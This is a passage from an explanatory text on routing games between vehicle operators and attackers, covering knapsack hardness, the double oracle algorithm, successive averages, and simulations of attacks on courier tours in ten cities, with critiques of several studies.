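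So far every edge has taken one unit of the budget to attack. When some edges take more than others, as in the model of Černý and colleagues, covering the edges with the largest products isn't always best. Suppose the budget is 10 units. Attacking edge 1 takes 6 units and adds 9 minutes on average, while attacking edge 2 or edge 3 takes 5 units and adds 7 minutes on average. Edge 1 has the largest product and gives the most delay per unit of budget, but covering it leaves only 4 units, which isn't enough for another edge. Covering edges 2 and 3 adds 14 minutes instead of 9.

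This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of items. Each edge is an item, its weight is the attack cost, and its value is d<sub>e</sub>x<sub>e</sub>. Černý and colleagues also include the normal travel time, c<sub>e</sub>x<sub>e</sub>, in the item value. That term should be left out because the vehicle spends this time whether or not the attacker covers the edge. Including it can make the attacker choose the wrong road. If the vehicle always uses both a 30-minute road where an attack adds 5 minutes and a 5-minute road where it adds 10, the formula with travel time values them at 35 and 15, but an attacker who can cover only one should choose the 5-minute road.

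Černý and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. Start with any knapsack problem with n items, and build a road of n edges in a row, with the start at one end and the destination at the other. The attack cost of edge i is the weight of item i, the delay is its value, the normal travel time is 1 minute, and the attack budget is the weight limit. The operator has only one route and so no decision to make. The trip takes n minutes plus the delays on the attacked edges, so the attacker's best plan is the most valuable set of items within the limit, and

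value of the game = n + value of the best knapsack.

A fast method for finding equilibria in every such game would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. Joining the two ends of the road into a ring extends the construction to tours. A ring has only one tour, so the game is hard even when the operator's travelling salesman problem is trivial.

This kind of hardness is mild in practice. If the attack costs are whole numbers, the attacker can go through the edges one at a time and record the largest delay achievable with each budget from 0 up to the limit. For each new edge and each budget, the attacker compares skipping the edge with attacking it and adding its delay to the best result for the remaining budget. With 190 edges and a budget of 100, this takes about 19,000 steps. The number of steps grows with the size of the budget, so the method becomes slow only when the costs need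 many digits. The problem is also easy if the attacker may attack part of an edge for part of the delay. The attacker then chooses edges in order of delay per unit of budget, starting with the highest. In the three-edge example, that means attacking all of edge 1 and four-fifths of edge 2, which adds 14.6 minutes.

Unequal costs also break the simple rule for attack probabilities. The average cost of a plan can't exceed the budget, but some probabilities that meet this condition don't correspond to any possible plan. Suppose that in the two-route example each road costs 6 to attack and the budget is 10. Attack probabilities of 0.93 on A and 0.73 on B have an average cost of 10, and they would make both routes take 19.33 minutes on average. But attacking both roads on the same day would cost 12, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and the value is still 16. The higher figure would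 be right only if the budget were an average over many days, so that the attacker could spend less than 10 on some days and more on others.

### When pairs of edges matter

With a deadline, the attack probability of each edge is not enough to determine the chance that the vehicle is late. In the two-stage trip with a 45-minute deadline, where each stage has a north road and a south road, the vehicle still arrives on time after one hit but is late after two.

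Suppose the attacker has two units and covers each of the four roads with probability 1/2. Every route then takes 40 minutes on average, however the attacker pairs the roads, but the chance of a late arrival depends on the pairing:

| How the attacker draws the pair | Average trip | Chance of being late on the operator's best route |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic sampling with one fixed list | 40 minutes | 0 |
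| Systematic sampling, reshuffling the list for each trip | 40 minutes | 1/6 |
| One coin toss for each stage | 40 minutes | 1/4 |

With a fixed list, the attacker uses only two pairs of roads. If the list order is first-stage north, first-stage south, second-stage north, second-stage south, the attacker covers either both north roads or both south roads. An operator who knows this changes sides halfway and is never late. Other fixed lists either have the same weakness against a different route or put both units on the same stage, where they can't both hit the vehicle. Reshuffling makes all six pairs equally likely, so any route meets two hits a sixth of the time. Tossing a coin to choose the road at each stage is better because it never puts both units on the same stage.

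If the trip could absorb two hits but not three, the attacker would have to plan the probability of hitting each triple of places. Xu and colleagues prove that it is already NP-hard to optimise over the pair probabilities that real plans can produce, even when the attacker can choose any k places.

In a related game, guards protect targets against a thief, and the guards correspond to the attacker's units. It matters which targets are guarded together, because the thief may see whether one target has a guard before choosing where to strike. In one example, two guards protect four targets, and they lose nothing on average if the thief sees nothing. If the thief can see target 1, the average loss is 4/3 when the guards always protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The loss falls to 8/9 when they use all six pairs but protect each target as often as before. The best plan also changes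 how often they protect each target, and reduces the loss to 1/3.

In the square, too, an operator who saw an attack on the north side could tell from the table of draws that the other unit was on the south or west side. Reshuffling the list before each draw makes an observed attack reveal less about the other unit's position, without changing any edge's probability of attack.

Pairs of edges matter in a different way when one hit ends the trip, because a second unit on the same route is wasted. Suppose the vehicle takes a route over edges a and b on 70% of trips and a route over edge c on the rest. If the delays are equal and add up, the attacker should cover a and b. If one hit stops the vehicle, the attacker should cover a and c, which stops every trip. In this second case, sorting the edges is not enough to find the best set. Jain and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even when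 every edge takes the same resources to attack, because a special case is the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list.

The operator's best response also becomes harder to find. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder who knows the probabilities of the possible sensor layouts but not today's layout. In general, the chance of getting through undetected can't be computed from a fixed set of edge lengths, so the intruder can't just look for a shortest path, and finding the best response is NP-hard.

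In some of these games, it is still enough for the attacker to choose an attack probability for each edge. For a route to have a given chance of being hit, the attack probabilities of its edges must add up to at least that chance. In *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, Matuschke (2022) considers games where each route's required chance of being hit is 1 minus a sum of fixed numbers attached to its edges. He proves that the condition is then sufficient exactly when the system of routes has a property related to the max-flow min-cut theorem. The paths of any directed network have this property.

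His result fixes the probability of covering each edge but lets the number of covered edges vary from day to day. If the attacker must use exactly k units every day, adding the probabilities along a route can overestimate the chance of interception. In an example from Tsai and colleagues' subway paper, three parallel roads lead to a first target and a single road continues to a second. A defender with two checkpoints covers each parallel road with probability 0.6 and the last road with probability 0.2, which add up to an 80% chance of catching anyone heading for the second target. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on a parallel road, so some intruders meet both. An intruder who picks a parallel road at random is therefore caught only 73% of the time. The defender could reach 80% by using one checkpoint on some days and three on others.

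## How can the game be solved when there are too many routes to list?

In a small game, a planner can list every route and every attack and solve a linear program for the best probabilities. The square with a depot and three customers has only three tours: one around the outside, one along both diagonals and the north and south sides, and one along both diagonals and the east and west sides. As before, an attack adds 24 minutes.

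Let x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities of the outer, north–south and east–west tours, and let v be the longest expected trip that the attacker can force. The operator's program is to make v as small as possible, subject to

- 64x<sub>1</sub> + 72x<sub>2</sub> + 48x<sub>3</sub> ≤ v (attack on the north or south side)
- 64x<sub>1</sub> + 48x<sub>2</sub> + 72x<sub>3</sub> ≤ v (attack on the east or west side)
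- 40x<sub>1</sub> + 72x<sub>2</sub> + 72x<sub>3</sub> ≤ v (attack on a diagonal)
- x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> = 1, with no x below 0.

The solution is 1/3 for each tour and v = 61.33. The software also reports a dual value for each of the first three lines, which is how much v would fall if every trip under that attack took one minute less. The dual values, 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, are the attacker's optimal probabilities. This makes sense because a milder attack saves the operator time only on the days when the attacker uses it.

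The program needs one variable for each tour and one constraint for each attack. With twenty places, a computer that listed a billion tours per second would take almost two years to list them all. Edge flows avoid this problem for paths but not for tours, so the planner needs a method that finds the few tours needed for an optimal strategy without listing the rest.

### The double oracle algorithm

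In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, described such a method for a robot that has to cross a building without spending much time in view of hidden sensors. An oracle here is a routine that finds a player's best response to a known mix, as a shortest-path or travelling salesman program does for the operator. The double oracle algorithm uses one for each side:

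1. Start with a short list of strategies for each player, even just one.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. A small linear program gives a mix for each side.
3. Find the operator's best response to the attacker's mix among all tours, listed or not. Its expected time is a lower limit on the value of the full game, because the attacker can force at least that much by keeping to this mix.
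4. Find the attacker's best response to the operator's mix among all attacks. The expected time is an upper limit, because the operator can keep to this mix and never do worse.
5. If the two limits are equal, stop. Otherwise add both best responses to the lists and go back to step 2.

When the limits are equal, neither player can gain by using a strategy outside the restricted game, so its solution is an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many strategies to add. In the worst case it adds all of them, which takes longer than solving the full program once.

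In the tour game, step 3 is a travelling salesman problem, and step 4 is a sort if all edges take the same resources to attack. In the checkpoint game, both best responses are hard to compute, and Jain and colleagues solve each as an integer program. In their tests, the small linear program in step 2 took much less time than either best response.

### The square, from one starting tour

Start with the outer tour on the operator's list and the north side on the attacker's. The algorithm then takes five rounds:

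| Round | Tours on the list | Edges on the list | Solution of the restricted game | Operator's best response | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outer | North | 64 minutes | East–west, 48 | Any side, 64 |
| 2 | Outer, east–west | North | 48 minutes | East–west, 48 | East, west or a diagonal, 72 |
| 3 | Outer, east–west | North, east | 64 minutes | North–south, 56 | Any side, 64 |
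| 4 | All three | North, east | 60 minutes | North–south or east–west, 60 | A diagonal, 72 |
| 5 | All three | North, east, one diagonal | 61.33 minutes | Any tour, 61.33 | Any edge, 61.33 |

In round 1, each player has one option. The operator would rather avoid the north side, so we add the east–west tour to the list. The attacker has no better option than the north side.

In round 2 the attacker can only cover the north side, so the operator always takes the east–west tour. That tour uses the east side, so the attacker adds the east side to its options.

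In round 3 the attacker can follow the operator to either the north or the east side, and the operator goes back to the outer tour. Several mixes are equally good for the attacker, and the table uses the one that covers the north side a third of the time and the east side two-thirds. The north–south tour avoids the east side and takes 56 minutes on average against this mix, so the operator adds it.

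In round 4, the operator chooses between the two diagonal tours with equal probability, and the attacker does the same between north and east. No tour averages less than 60 minutes against that attacker. But both diagonal tours use both diagonals, so the attacker can force a time of 72 minutes by covering one diagonal, and adds that diagonal to its options.

In round 5 the operator takes each tour a third of the time, and the attacker covers north with probability 4/9, east with probability 4/9 and the diagonal with probability 1/9. Every tour takes 61.33 minutes on average against this attacker. The average is also 61.33 minutes whichever edge the attacker covers against this operator, including the three edges that aren't on the list. The algorithm stops because the limits are equal.

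The attacker's plan differs from the earlier symmetric one, which covers all six edges, but both are optimal. Which one the algorithm finds depends on the starting strategies and how the software breaks ties.

### Stopping early

The equilibrium gap is the difference between the upper and lower limits. The limits don't improve in every round, but each one remains valid, so the planner can keep the best of each. After round 4, the best lower limit is 60, from that round, and the best upper limit is 64, from the outer tour in rounds 1 and 3, so the gap is 4 minutes. An operator who stopped here and always drove the outer tour would know that no other plan could save more than 4 minutes on average, though the true saving is 2.67 minutes.

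On a large network, closing the last part of the gap can take a long time. Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm on a fully connected network of 50 places with two checkpoints. It needed about 310 rounds to find the exact solution, but the gap was down to 1% of the largest possible payoff after about 210.

Jain and colleagues tried initial strategies that placed checkpoints on a smallest cut or near the sources and targets, but saw no significant improvement. Some runs became slower because the lists were longer.

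### Why a few strategies are usually enough

When delays add up, the expected delay from a mix of tours depends only on how likely the mix is to use each edge. With twenty places there are 190 edge-use probabilities, and those at each place must add up to 2, which leaves 170 free to vary. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a flat-sided shape with 170 dimensions is a weighted average of at most 171 corners. So for any mix the operator might choose, some mix of at most 171 tours has the same edge-use probabilities and is equally good. This holds for any number of attack units. The square has six edges and four places, which leaves 2 free numbers, so at most 3 tours are needed.

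Tests suggest that the algorithm usually tries a modest number of tours, although this limit doesn't guarantee that. McMahan and colleagues modelled a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with tables and boxes as obstacles for a game of laser tag, as a grid of cells. Each step of the robot carried a penalty of about 1, plus an extra 10 to 20 if it was in view of the sensor. The algorithm took between 14 and 47 rounds in seven versions of the problem, and 15 to 17 in the version with the finest grid, which had more than 60,000 cells. Each round adds at most one path and one sensor position, so the restricted games stayed small. In one solution, four of the 32 sensor positions had 99% of the probability.

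The robot's problem is a path problem, so a single linear program could also have solved it, but the double oracle was much faster. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 sensor positions, the double oracle took 18 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, though the linear program was also running short of memory. The double oracle spent at least 90% of its time finding paths, and shortest-path methods are much faster than general linear programming.

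McMahan and colleagues also tested a single oracle version, which adds only paths and gives the attacker its full list from the start. It was slower than the double oracle in every test, mainly because storing the whole list took a lot of memory. The tour game with additive delays and equal attack costs avoids this drawback, since the attacker needs no list at all. With k units, the attacker can choose the attack probabilities q<sub>e</sub> directly:

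$$\max_{q,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \sum_{e\in T}(c_e+d_e q_e)\;\text{ for each listed tour } T,\qquad \sum_e q_e = k,\quad 0\le q_e\le 1 .$$

With twenty places, this program has 191 variables for any number of units. It is the master problem from Israeli and Wood's method for shortest paths, but it uses tours instead of paths and attack probabilities instead of yes-or-no attacks. The dual values of the tour constraints give the operator's mixed strategy. The variable t is also an upper limit on the value of the game, because the attacker can already use every attack. This limit never rises, because each new tour gives the operator more choice. Starting from the outer tour, the square takes three rounds instead of five, with upper limits of 64, 64 and 61.33.

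### When the tour solver is only approximate

The stopping test assumes that the operator's best response is optimal. With many stops, a planner may have to use a program that finds a good tour without proving it is the shortest. How much this matters depends on what the program guarantees.

Suppose the program always finds a tour at most ρ times as long as the shortest, where ρ is a number slightly above 1. The attacker's best response is exact. The algorithm stops when neither routine finds anything better than the value of the restricted game, which we can call r. Three facts then hold:

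- The operator's mix keeps the expected trip to at most r, because no attack does better against it.
- The program's tour takes at least r against the attacker's mix, so the shortest tour takes at least r/ρ.
- The value V of the full game is therefore between r/ρ and r.

It follows that

$$V \;\le\; r \;\le\; \rho V .$$

So if the operator's program always finds a tour within 1% of the shortest, the operator's plan is within 1% of the best possible. The attacker's mix is within the same factor of the best possible, since it forces at least r/ρ. If the attacker's routine is also approximate, finding an attack that gives at least 1/σ of the longest expected trip, the operator's plan is within a factor of ρσ.

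This guarantee has several conditions. The first is that the program's factor must hold for the travel times under attack. Christofides' method, for example, guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest only if no detour is shorter than the direct edge, and an attack can violate that condition. If the attacker always covers the north side of the square, the direct trip along it takes 34 minutes, while going through a third corner takes 24. The method still works if the vehicle may pass through a stop more than once, because the planner can then use the quickest-path times as distances.

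The factor also applies to the whole trip, including the ordinary driving. In the square, a 5% guarantee would allow 64.4 minutes, which is worse than driving the outer tour every day. A solver's tours are often better than its guarantee, but showing this requires a lower limit. Exact solvers provide one even if the planner stops them early. If a solver has proved that no tour takes less than 60 minutes against the attacker's current mix, then the value of the game is at least 60 minutes, even if the solver hasn't found the shortest tour.

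This suggests a faster way to run the algorithm. In the early rounds, any tour that beats the current value improves the restricted game, so a quick heuristic is good enough. The planner needs the slow exact solver only when the heuristic finds no such tour.

Without a guarantee or a lower limit, the algorithm can stop too soon. Suppose a heuristic never finds the east–west tour. The lists then stop growing with only the outer and north–south tours found, and the algorithm reports an equilibrium at 64 minutes. The operator can guarantee at most 64 minutes by taking the outer tour. But the game's value is lower, and the attacker's plan doesn't guarantee 64. For example, an attacker who covers north, south and east a third of the time each would expect to force 64 minutes, but the east–west tour takes only 56 against that plan.

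If the heuristic is on the attacker's side, the attacker's guarantee still holds but the operator's does not. *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a double oracle of this kind for police cars that try to catch a fleeing criminal. It finds the criminal's escape route with an exact shortest-path calculation and the police patrols with a greedy rule, which sends a car to the nearest place where it can meet an escape route not yet covered. The rule has no proven approximation factor. The paper compares this method with an exact one on a road network of central Kolkata with 461 junctions. In 12 of the 25 cases, both methods found a solution. The probability of catching the criminal was the same in seven of these, and in the other five it was lower under the greedy method by between 0.086 and 0.385.

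Samanta and colleagues describe the results as close to the exact ones, but a drop from 1 to 0.615 is large. The greedy rule may not be the only cause, because the fast method also treats catches at different places as independent. The results table also has two pairs of cases with identical inputs but different answers. In one pair, the method gives a chance of 0.615 for one case and 1 for the other.

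### Successive averages

Bell's *Games, Heuristics, and Risk Averseness in Vehicle Routing Problems* uses the method of successive averages, rather than a linear program, to solve the freight carrier's game against an imaginary opponent. The carrier can keep its existing routing software, because in every round the software takes an ordinary table of travel costs and finds tours for it.

*Link-Based Multi-Class Hazmat Routing-Scheduling Problem* (Szeto, Farahani and Sumalee, 2017) calls this opponent a demon and traces the idea through Bell's later work on hazardous materials. In its model, a more cautious planner can add demons, each of which causes one incident. The method avoids listing routes by solving for the flow on each road and then extracting routes from the flows. This works for the paper's shipments, which each travel from one origin to one destination, but not for tours.

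The method of successive averages works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for the attack probabilities, such as equal ones.
2. Add the expected delays to the travel times and find the best tour.
3. In round N, give this tour a weight of 1/N and the average of all earlier tours a weight of 1 − 1/N.
4. Find the edge where an attack does most harm to the averaged plan, and average it into the attack probabilities with the same weights.
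5. Repeat until the averages settle down.

Game theorists call this scheme fictitious play. Each player treats the opponent's average behaviour so far as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that, in every finite zero-sum game, the payoffs guaranteed by the players' average strategies converge to the value of the game if the best responses are exact.

The square shows how the method behaves. If each edge starts with attack probability 1/6, the first four rounds are:

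| Round | New tour | Operator's averaged plan | Longest expected trip | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outer | Outer every day | 64 | North |
| 2 | East–west | Outer 1/2, east–west 1/2 | 68 | East |
| 3 | North–south | Each tour 1/3 | 61.33 | North |
| 4 | East–west | Outer 1/4, north–south 1/4, east–west 1/2 | 64 | |

The operator reaches the best plan in round 3 and leaves it in round 4. In round 3 every edge is equally good for the attacker. The attacker's choice of the north side shifts its average, which draws the operator's next tour to the east–west side. As the weight 1/N shrinks, both the swings and the corrections become smaller, so a bad tour from an early round takes a long time to fade. The double oracle can drop a tour at once because it recalculates the whole mix in every round.

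A planner who uses successive averages should therefore calculate the longest expected trip in every round and keep the plan for which it is shortest. The planner should also save each round's tour, because the driver needs a whole tour and the averaged road probabilities don't provide one. If the driver takes the tour from a past round picked at random, the chance of using each road exactly matches its averaged probability.

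### Hazardous loads with heuristic tours

*Oyun Teorisi ve Tabu Araması Yoluyla Tehlikeli Maddelerin Araç Rotalama Problemine Risk* (Aslan and Bell, 2026) applies successive averages to routing lorries that carry dangerous materials from a depot to many customers. Each road has a normal cost and a much higher cost if an incident happens on it, and the opponent can make one road fail. This is the additive game with one attack unit, but with possibly several vehicles of limited capacity. The paper replaces the exact best response with two heuristics, the savings algorithm and tabu search.

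The savings algorithm begins with a separate round trip to each customer. It then joins trips, starting with the pair of customers whose link saves the most, as long as the combined load fits in one vehicle. In the square without an attack, the three round trips take 20, 28 and 20 minutes. Linking the far corner to either of its neighbours saves 14 minutes, because one 10-minute side replaces a 14-minute drive and a 10-minute drive. The algorithm makes both links, which produces the outer tour and reduces the total from 68 minutes to 40. Aslan and Bell calculate the savings from expected costs, so the savings change with the failure probabilities.

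Tabu search then improves the routes by moving or swapping customers between vehicles. It accepts the best available change even if it makes the solution worse, which lets it leave a solution that no single change can improve. It forbids reversing each swap for a fixed number of steps so that it doesn't go straight back. Further exchanges of edges shorten the individual routes.

The main test has 20 customers and 20 vehicles that can each carry 1,500 units. A failed road costs at least 1,400. The expected cost settled at 5,393.2 with the savings algorithm alone and at 5,318.1 with tabu search, 1.4% lower. The improvement shrank on smaller problems, to 0.4% with 10 customers. When the vehicles could carry 2,500 units, the cost was 5,275.2. Aslan and Bell report this as a 2.2% saving over the savings algorithm result, but it is only 0.8% below the tabu search result.

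The study reports both 5,393.2 and 5,318.1 as equilibrium costs of the same game, but a zero-sum game has only one value, so at least one of these figures isn't it. A better heuristic might lower the second figure too. When the routing step is heuristic, the averages settle where the heuristic can't improve them, which need not be an equilibrium. An exact solver could have provided a lower bound on the value by finding the best routes once against the final failure probabilities, but the study doesn't include this check for the 20-customer problem.

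It does include one for a smaller problem. With five customers and one vehicle there are 120 orders, and a linear program over all of them gives the exact solution. Only three orders have positive probability:

| Order of stops | Probability |
|---|---|
| Depot, 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, depot | 0.55 |
| Depot, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, depot | 0.24 |
| Depot, 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, depot | 0.21 |

All three use the roads from the depot to customers 1 and 2 and the road between 4 and 5. After about 100 rounds, successive averages gave an expected cost of 88.70, compared with the exact value of 88.71. The road probabilities were less accurate. For example, the road between 3 and 5 had a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.76. Aslan and Bell explain that many mixes have nearly the same expected cost, so the cost converges long before the probabilities do.

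The figure of 88.70 is slightly below the game's value of 88.71. No plan can guarantee the dispatcher a cost below the value, so 88.70 can't be the averaged plan's cost against the worst possible failure. It is probably the cost of one player's average against the other's, which can be above or below the value. Aslan and Bell treat 5,318.1 as an upper limit on the expected cost, whichever road fails. That is correct only if they calculated it against the worst failure.

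They also suggest using the failure probabilities to find the critical roads, because they say the set of roads with zero probability is the same in every equilibrium. The square is a counterexample, since the attacker covers all six edges with positive probability in the symmetric plan, but the double oracle found an equally good plan that never covers the south side, the west side or one of the diagonals. A planner would do better to list every road that ties for the worst attack against the operator's plan, which in the square are all six.

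### Randomising the streets first and the order second

The armoured vans of Duyckaerts and colleagues follow a two-step plan, with one linear program for the streets in each order of the banks and then a random choice of order. Let Z(r) be the robber's best expected payoff against the street plan for order r. To find the probability of each order, they first scale these payoffs and then use

$$p_r=\frac{1-\tilde Z(r)}{\sum_k \left(1-\tilde Z(k)\right)},$$

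where the tilde marks the scaled payoff. If three orders have scaled payoffs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

The formula treats each order separately, so it does not account for how much the orders overlap. Suppose the robber can expect 0.4 from each of three orders if the ambush is in the best place for that order, and 0.2 if it is not. The best place is the same for the first two orders but different for the third. The formula gives each order probability 1/3, and the robber can expect 0.33 by preparing for the first two. If the van takes the third order half the time, the robber can expect only 0.3.

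As an alternative, *Ambush avoidance in Vehicle Routing for valuable delivery* treats the choice of order as a game. The van picks an order and the robber prepares for one, so the payoff table has a row and a column for each order. The robber gets Z(r) for guessing correctly and at most that otherwise. The paper reports that mixing the orders lowers the robber's payoff further in scenarios based on Cambridge, Massachusetts.

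This table contains only the robber's best ambush for each order, but a junction that is second best for every order might be the best one against the mix. In the example, a junction that gives the robber 0.35 for every order would beat the 0.3 from the table. The planner can check for this by adding up, over all the orders in the mix, the chance that the van passes each junction. With 50 junctions this takes almost no time, and it gives a true upper limit on the game's value. To get a lower limit, the planner has to find the best combination of order and streets against the robber's mix, as in a double oracle. The two-step method also fixes the streets for each order without regard to the other orders, so the final plan may not be the best even if the mix of orders is exact.

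Finally, they use a second linear program to choose among street plans that are equally good in the worst case. The first program minimizes only the robber's best payoff, so it may leave other junctions with more risk than necessary. The second keeps the best payoff at that minimum and minimizes the sum of the payoffs over all junctions. This doesn't help against a perfectly informed robber, but it does help if the robber picks a junction for some other reason.

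### Learning and sampling on very large street networks

Recent work on games between police teams and fugitives uses neural networks instead of exact best responses. Policy-space response oracles keep the structure of the double oracle but train a network by trial and error to play each best response. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need best responses, because errors in them build up from round to round. One network builds the fugitive's route one junction at a time, and another builds the police placement one road at a time. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Training on sampled games adjusts both networks to reduce a measure of error that is lowest at an equilibrium. To avoid settling too early on one good route, the method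 sets aside the first choice it draws and learns from a second one. In tests with up to about 20,000 possible routes or placements for one side, it ended with a much smaller equilibrium gap than the policy-space method after the same number of sampled games. On the smallest network, with 92 routes and 121 placements, an earlier method that lists every strategy did slightly better. The new method also beat the policy-space method on the largest network, which had 10,000 junctions and 31,660 roads. However, Zhuang and colleagues used the equilibrium gap only for games small enough to list, so the method's distance from equilibrium on that network is unknown.

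## What happened when courier tours were attacked in simulations of real cities?

Shah and Nagaraja wrote the lists of strategies for their 2019 courier game themselves, whereas the double oracle builds its list by computing best responses. They chose nine rules an attacker might use to pick roads and three a courier might use to pick a route, simulated all 27 pairings in real cities and looked for equilibria in the results. Couriers who took the shortest route did very badly, and randomising the route usually helped. The claims about equilibria are less certain, partly because each side had so few options.

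### The couriers and the cities

The London data came from a courier company, eCourier, and cover about half a million deliveries over eight weeks in 2007. The simulation used 83,330 schedules. Each delivery has a window, from the earliest to the latest acceptable time, that lasts 2.2 hours on average. The average tour takes about 11 hours. The Beijing data cover 75 million deliveries by 30,000 couriers over three months. The average window there is 30 minutes, and the average tour takes about 4 hours.

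Shah and Nagaraja had street maps but no courier data for eight other cities (Birmingham, Boston, Bristol, Cambridge in England, Chicago, Delhi, Edinburgh and Glasgow), so they simulated the London couriers there. They placed each courier's first stop at random, then chose each later stop at random so that the travel time from the previous stop matched London's. They also kept the London delivery windows. This is a reasonable way to compare street layouts, but it gives little information about how couriers work in a city such as Delhi.

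The attacker has 30 units and knows the road map and the traffic, but not the couriers' schedules. Vehicles drive at the speed limit, there is no congestion, and couriers don't tell each other where they were ambushed. Each ambush delays a courier by 10 minutes, so a vehicle that would otherwise arrive at the start of an average London delivery window can be ambushed 13 times and still deliver on time.

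The study refers to ten cities in some places and twelve in others, but it names and gives results for only ten. This doesn't affect the individual results, but the claim that all twelve road networks have vulnerable locations is supported by evidence from only ten.

### Nine ways to choose the roads

The simplest rule picks roads at random and serves as a baseline. Three rules look for important roads or junctions, and the other five look for the few roads that connect one part of a city to another.

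The betweenness of a road is the share of all shortest paths between pairs of junctions that use it, and the betweenness rule covers the roads with the highest shares. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods joined by one bridge, and each neighbourhood has three junctions that all have direct roads to each other. The town has seven roads, including the bridge, and 15 pairs of junctions. The bridge is on the shortest path for 9 of the 15 pairs, or 60%, and no other road is on more than 4.

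The degree rule covers roads at the junctions where the most roads meet. In the example, these are the two ends of the bridge, so the rule treats the bridge the same as the four other roads that meet there. The eigenvector rule gives a junction a high score if its neighbours have high scores, so the highest scores tend to be in a dense city centre.

Two of the other rules, Botgrep and Infomap, use random walks, in which a driver turns at random at every junction. The driver spends a long time in a neighbourhood with few exits, so the walks can be used to find the neighbourhoods and the roads between them. Botgrep, which Nagaraja and others developed to find networks of hijacked computers, uses short walks, while Infomap uses a few long ones.

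The last three rules use modularity, which measures how much more densely the junctions in each group are connected than we would expect by chance. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when a road joins junctions i and j and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the number of roads at junction i, and m is the total number of roads, the standard definition is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,\,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right).$$

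Dividing the example town at the bridge gives Q = 0.36, while treating it as one group gives 0. The three rules use greedy, hierarchical and eigenvector-based methods to search for the division with the largest Q, and the attacker then covers roads between the groups. The greedy and hierarchical rules give the same critical delay in 29 of 30 comparisons, so the attacker effectively has eight rules.

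These rules stand in for a best response, which here would cover the roads that couriers use most. Betweenness estimates which roads those are if couriers take shortest paths and trips between all pairs of junctions are equally common. The five rules based on connections between neighbourhoods don't depend on how couriers choose their routes, because anyone travelling between neighbourhoods has to use one of the connecting roads. The inspector in Washburn and Wood's smuggling game watches the smallest cut for the same reason.

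### Three ways to drive

The first routing rule takes the shortest path from stop to stop. The second is meant to avoid central roads. It scores each road by taking the degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality of the junction at its far end and dividing their product by their sum, then picks the route with the lowest total score. Shah and Nagaraja call this score a harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of three numbers has a different formula.

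The second rule gave little protection against the betweenness attack, even though that attack covers the roads the rule should avoid. In six of the ten cities, the share of late deliveries that were very late was at least as high as under shortest-path routing. One reason may be that the rule scores junctions, so a quiet side street leading into a busy junction gets the same penalty as the main road.

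The third rule, called Mixnet, comes from research on sending messages anonymously. It gives every road a random score between 0 and 1 and takes the route with the lowest total. Each courier uses different scores, so the attacker can't predict the route. The rule is already a mixed strategy over routes, though the study treats it as a single option.

As described, the scores don't depend on travel times. In the two-route example at the start, where A takes 10 minutes and B takes 12, an operator using this rule would take each road half the time, which happens to be optimal. But if a junction divides A into two edges, the rule adds two random numbers for A and only one for B, so the operator takes A one time in six. An attacker who covers B then makes the average trip 20 minutes, the same as if the operator always drove A and the attacker covered it. So the probabilities depend partly on how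 the map divides roads into edges.

Shah and Nagaraja also describe two simpler defences: turning at random at each junction, and choosing at random among routes that share no roads. They write that both did badly against all the attacks but give no results for either. The sentence introducing this claim nearly repeats one in an earlier paper by Nagaraja, where it referred to a different experiment and was supported by a graph.

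### Late deliveries

In London, most attacks did little harm to couriers on shortest paths, but the betweenness attack made about 70% of their deliveries late. When the couriers randomised their routes, it made none late. Botgrep, the other effective attack, made fewer deliveries late than betweenness when couriers took shortest paths. Randomising helped much less against Botgrep, because random routes still have to use the roads that connect neighbourhoods.

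The betweenness attack also did great damage elsewhere. Shah and Nagaraja found that under shortest-path routing it made close to 80–100% of deliveries late in most cities and 60% in Chicago, where the street grid offers many similar routes. They found that randomising roughly halved the failure rate in most cities, but 10 to 30 units could still make 20–50% of deliveries late in many of them.

The study prints a complete set of numbers only for critical delays, meaning deliveries late by more than half the window, or 1.1 hours in London. The figures are percentages of late deliveries, not of all deliveries:

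| City | Betweenness attack, shortest paths | Betweenness attack, randomised routes | Worst attack on randomised routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 65 | 1 | 30 (Botgrep) |
| Beijing | 94 | 10 | 54 (greedy or hierarchical modularity) |
| Birmingham | 96 | 2 | 13 (Botgrep) |
| Boston | 97 | 0 | 9 (random) |
| Bristol | 85 | 25 | 77 (eigenvector centrality) |
| Cambridge | 100 | 75 | 89 (Botgrep) |
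| Chicago | 34 | 1 | 62 (Botgrep) |
| Delhi | 98 | 3 | 68 (greedy or hierarchical modularity) |
| Edinburgh | 81 | 1 | 66 (eigenvector centrality) |
| Glasgow | 94 | 6 | 52 (Infomap) |

Randomising routes nearly eliminates critical delays from the betweenness attack in most cities, but in every city another attack is more effective against randomised routes. In Chicago, the worst case is 62% for a courier who randomises and 34% for one who takes shortest paths.

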